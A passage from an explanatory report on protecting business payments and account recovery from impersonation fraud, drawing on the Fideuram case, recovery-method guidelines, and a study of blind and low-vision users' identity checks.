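| The same administrator can reset both accounts | The fraudster takes over both by fooling one person | Two administrators have to agree to a reset |

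On the €50,000 call, the second approver should therefore check the director's approval and also ring the supplier, Hartwell Supplies, on the number the company used before the letter about the new bank account arrived. This is the best chance of catching the forgery, since the director approved the payment in good faith. The agent can prepare the case, but it shouldn't give the approver the phone number from the letter or present the letter's claims as established fact.

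### Delays, payee checks and limits

The Fideuram case also suggests how quickly stolen money disappears. On 25 February, the Portuguese bank Banco BPI warned Fideuram that the transactions looked suspicious. Fideuram got back all the money it had sent to Hong Kong that day, but only a quarter of the roughly €52.6 million it had sent to Portugal over the previous two days was still there to freeze. Different banks were involved, so timing may not be the only reason for the difference, but Il Post notes that a receiving bank can block money only while it is still in the account.

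Holding a payment before it leaves is safer than chasing it afterwards. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the company's €50,000 payments to new payees is still fraudulent after every other check, and a one-day hold would expose half of those. The hold is then worth up to

0.001 × 0.5 × €50,000 = €25

per payment, which is probably more than a day's delay costs on a planned invoice. But a delay does nothing unless somebody uses it. Banco BPI raised the alarm because money had arrived. If Fideuram had merely held the first transfer for two days, that warning might never have come. During the hold, the company should notify people who had no part in the request, including the supplier's existing contact, and let any of them stop the payment.

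Checking that the payee's name matches the account would probably not have flagged the Fideuram transfers if the forged instructions correctly named the companies that held the accounts. But a person could still have asked why buying an international bank, the purpose the fake Messina gave, required payments to several Portuguese companies.

Payment limits reduce the loss even when everybody is fooled. A weekly limit of €10 million on payments to new payees would have capped Fideuram's loss at that amount before any recovery, allowing the first transfer and perhaps part of the second day's. The limit has to cover all new payees together, or the fraudsters can get around it by adding another company. The people requesting the payment also can't be allowed to lift it, because a chairman who believes in an urgent secret deal will ask for an exception.

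### Replacing a lost phone or key

Suppose a caller tells the agent, "I've lost my phone, please register my new one." If the agent does so after hearing the director's voice and a date of birth, the fraudster has no need to defeat the passkey. If an attack on the passkey works 0.1% of the time and an attack on recovery works 10% of the time, a fraudster who can try both succeeds

1 − (0.999 × 0.90) ≈ 10.1%

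of the time. A perfect passkey would lower this only to 10%.

Temoshok and colleagues recognize four main ways to recover an account:

| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Saved recovery code | The user gets a long random code at enrollment and keeps it offline, for example on paper. It works once. |
| Issued recovery code | The service sends a code to an address already on file. It expires after 10 minutes by text or voice call, or 24 hours by email. |
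| Recovery contact | The service sends a code to a trusted person whom the user named earlier, and that person passes it on. |
| Repeated identity proofing | The user proves their identity again, as they did when they opened the account. |

For accounts that use two factors, the guidelines require either two codes from different methods, one code plus an authenticator the user still has, or repeated identity proofing. A fraudster who has taken over the director's number by SIM swap could receive an issued code, but that code alone wouldn't be enough to recover the account. The guidelines say that recovery may involve long waits, but don't require one.

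A company whose director can release €50,000 could reasonably be stricter:

1. The agent accepts the report of a lost phone on fairly light proof, and the authentication service suspends the old key at once.
2. The service notifies every contact that was on file before the report, including a colleague, and tells them how to stop the recovery.
3. The director proves their identity again, preferably in person, with an identity document that the company compares with its original records.
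4. The service waits 72 hours, however urgent the caller says the matter is. Any objection stops the process until someone has investigated it.
5. The director registers the new phone, and the service permanently cancels the old key.
6. For a week, the director can't change the contacts on file, and lower payment limits apply.

Reporting a loss should be much easier than getting a new key. A fraudster could abuse step 1 to lock the director out, but Temoshok and colleagues judge that leaving a compromised key active is usually worse than cancelling a good one by mistake. They also recommend that users keep at least two means of authentication. With a spare key in the office safe, the director could undo a false report within minutes and would rarely need recovery. A deputy with their own key and payment authority can deal with the supplier's deadline during the wait, so nobody has to shorten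 it.

The notices in step 2 need the same independence as second approvers. If the director has three separate contacts and would miss a notice sent to each one 20% of the time, the chance of missing all three is 0.8%. But if the notices are a text, an email and an app alert that all go to the stolen phone, the thief sees them and the director sees none. At least one notice should therefore go to another person or to a device kept elsewhere.

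### People who depend on the telephone

Some people can't complete these stronger checks without help. Oommen and Sharma (2026), in *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, studied how blind and low-vision people prove their identity to US government services. They analyzed 219 Reddit posts and interviewed 13 or 16 people; the paper gives both numbers, but mostly 16. For several interviewees, the telephone was the main accessible way to deal with the Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits. One participant feared that cloning would make voices unreliable as proof of identity while visual checks remained inaccessible to blind people.

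The alternatives often failed them. One participant lost access to benefit letters because the website rejected every photo of their ID. Another was stuck at login because the page required a new code each time they left it to fetch the one sent by email. At a Social Security office, people who couldn't use the terminal's screen had to say their Social Security numbers aloud in front of others. A check meant to be stricter than a phone call can therefore expose the details a fraudster would need to impersonate someone by phone.

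In early 2025 the agency removed phone verification for many services, so people had to verify online or travel to an office. After protests from disability advocates and others, it exempted applications for disability benefits and Medicare from the office visit. Oommen and Sharma argue that people who can't use an official route find workarounds, such as giving a helper their passwords, and that these undermine the security the route was meant to provide. Their sample is small, and their study concerns government benefits rather than voice agents. Still, a company that stopped accepting phone requests could expect some of the same workarounds.

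The paper cites an earlier survey in which 325 blind and low-vision people rated fingerprints the most accessible and trusted way to authenticate on a phone. A fingerprint can unlock a passkey, so these customers can have the same protection as everyone else if the software around the passkey is accessible to them.

| Obstacle | Alternative |
|---|---|
| Photographing an identity document | Holding a passport with a chip against a phone, or an appointment with trained staff, at home if necessary |
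| Scanning one's face | A passkey unlocked by fingerprint, or a hardware key with a button |
| Reading the payment details on a screen | An app that works with a screen reader, speaks the amount and payee, and confirms the result |
| Entering a code before it expires | The full ten minutes that NIST allows, and a page that doesn't restart |
| Keeping a printed recovery code | The same code in braille |
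| Sharing a password with a helper | A separate credential for the helper, with limited permissions |

Customers who have only an ordinary telephone are harder to protect. A callback with a keypad PIN is probably the best check for them, but a fraudster can still trick someone into revealing the PIN. To compensate, the company can hold large payments and also call a second person, whom the customer has chosen in advance, on a stored number. Customers should be able to arrange this at enrollment. The agent shouldn't drop a check when a caller says they are blind, because a fraudster could make the same claim.

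Recovery notices also have to arrive in a form the customer can use. A posted letter gives a blind customer no warning until someone reads it to them, and that person may be the one who asked for the new key.
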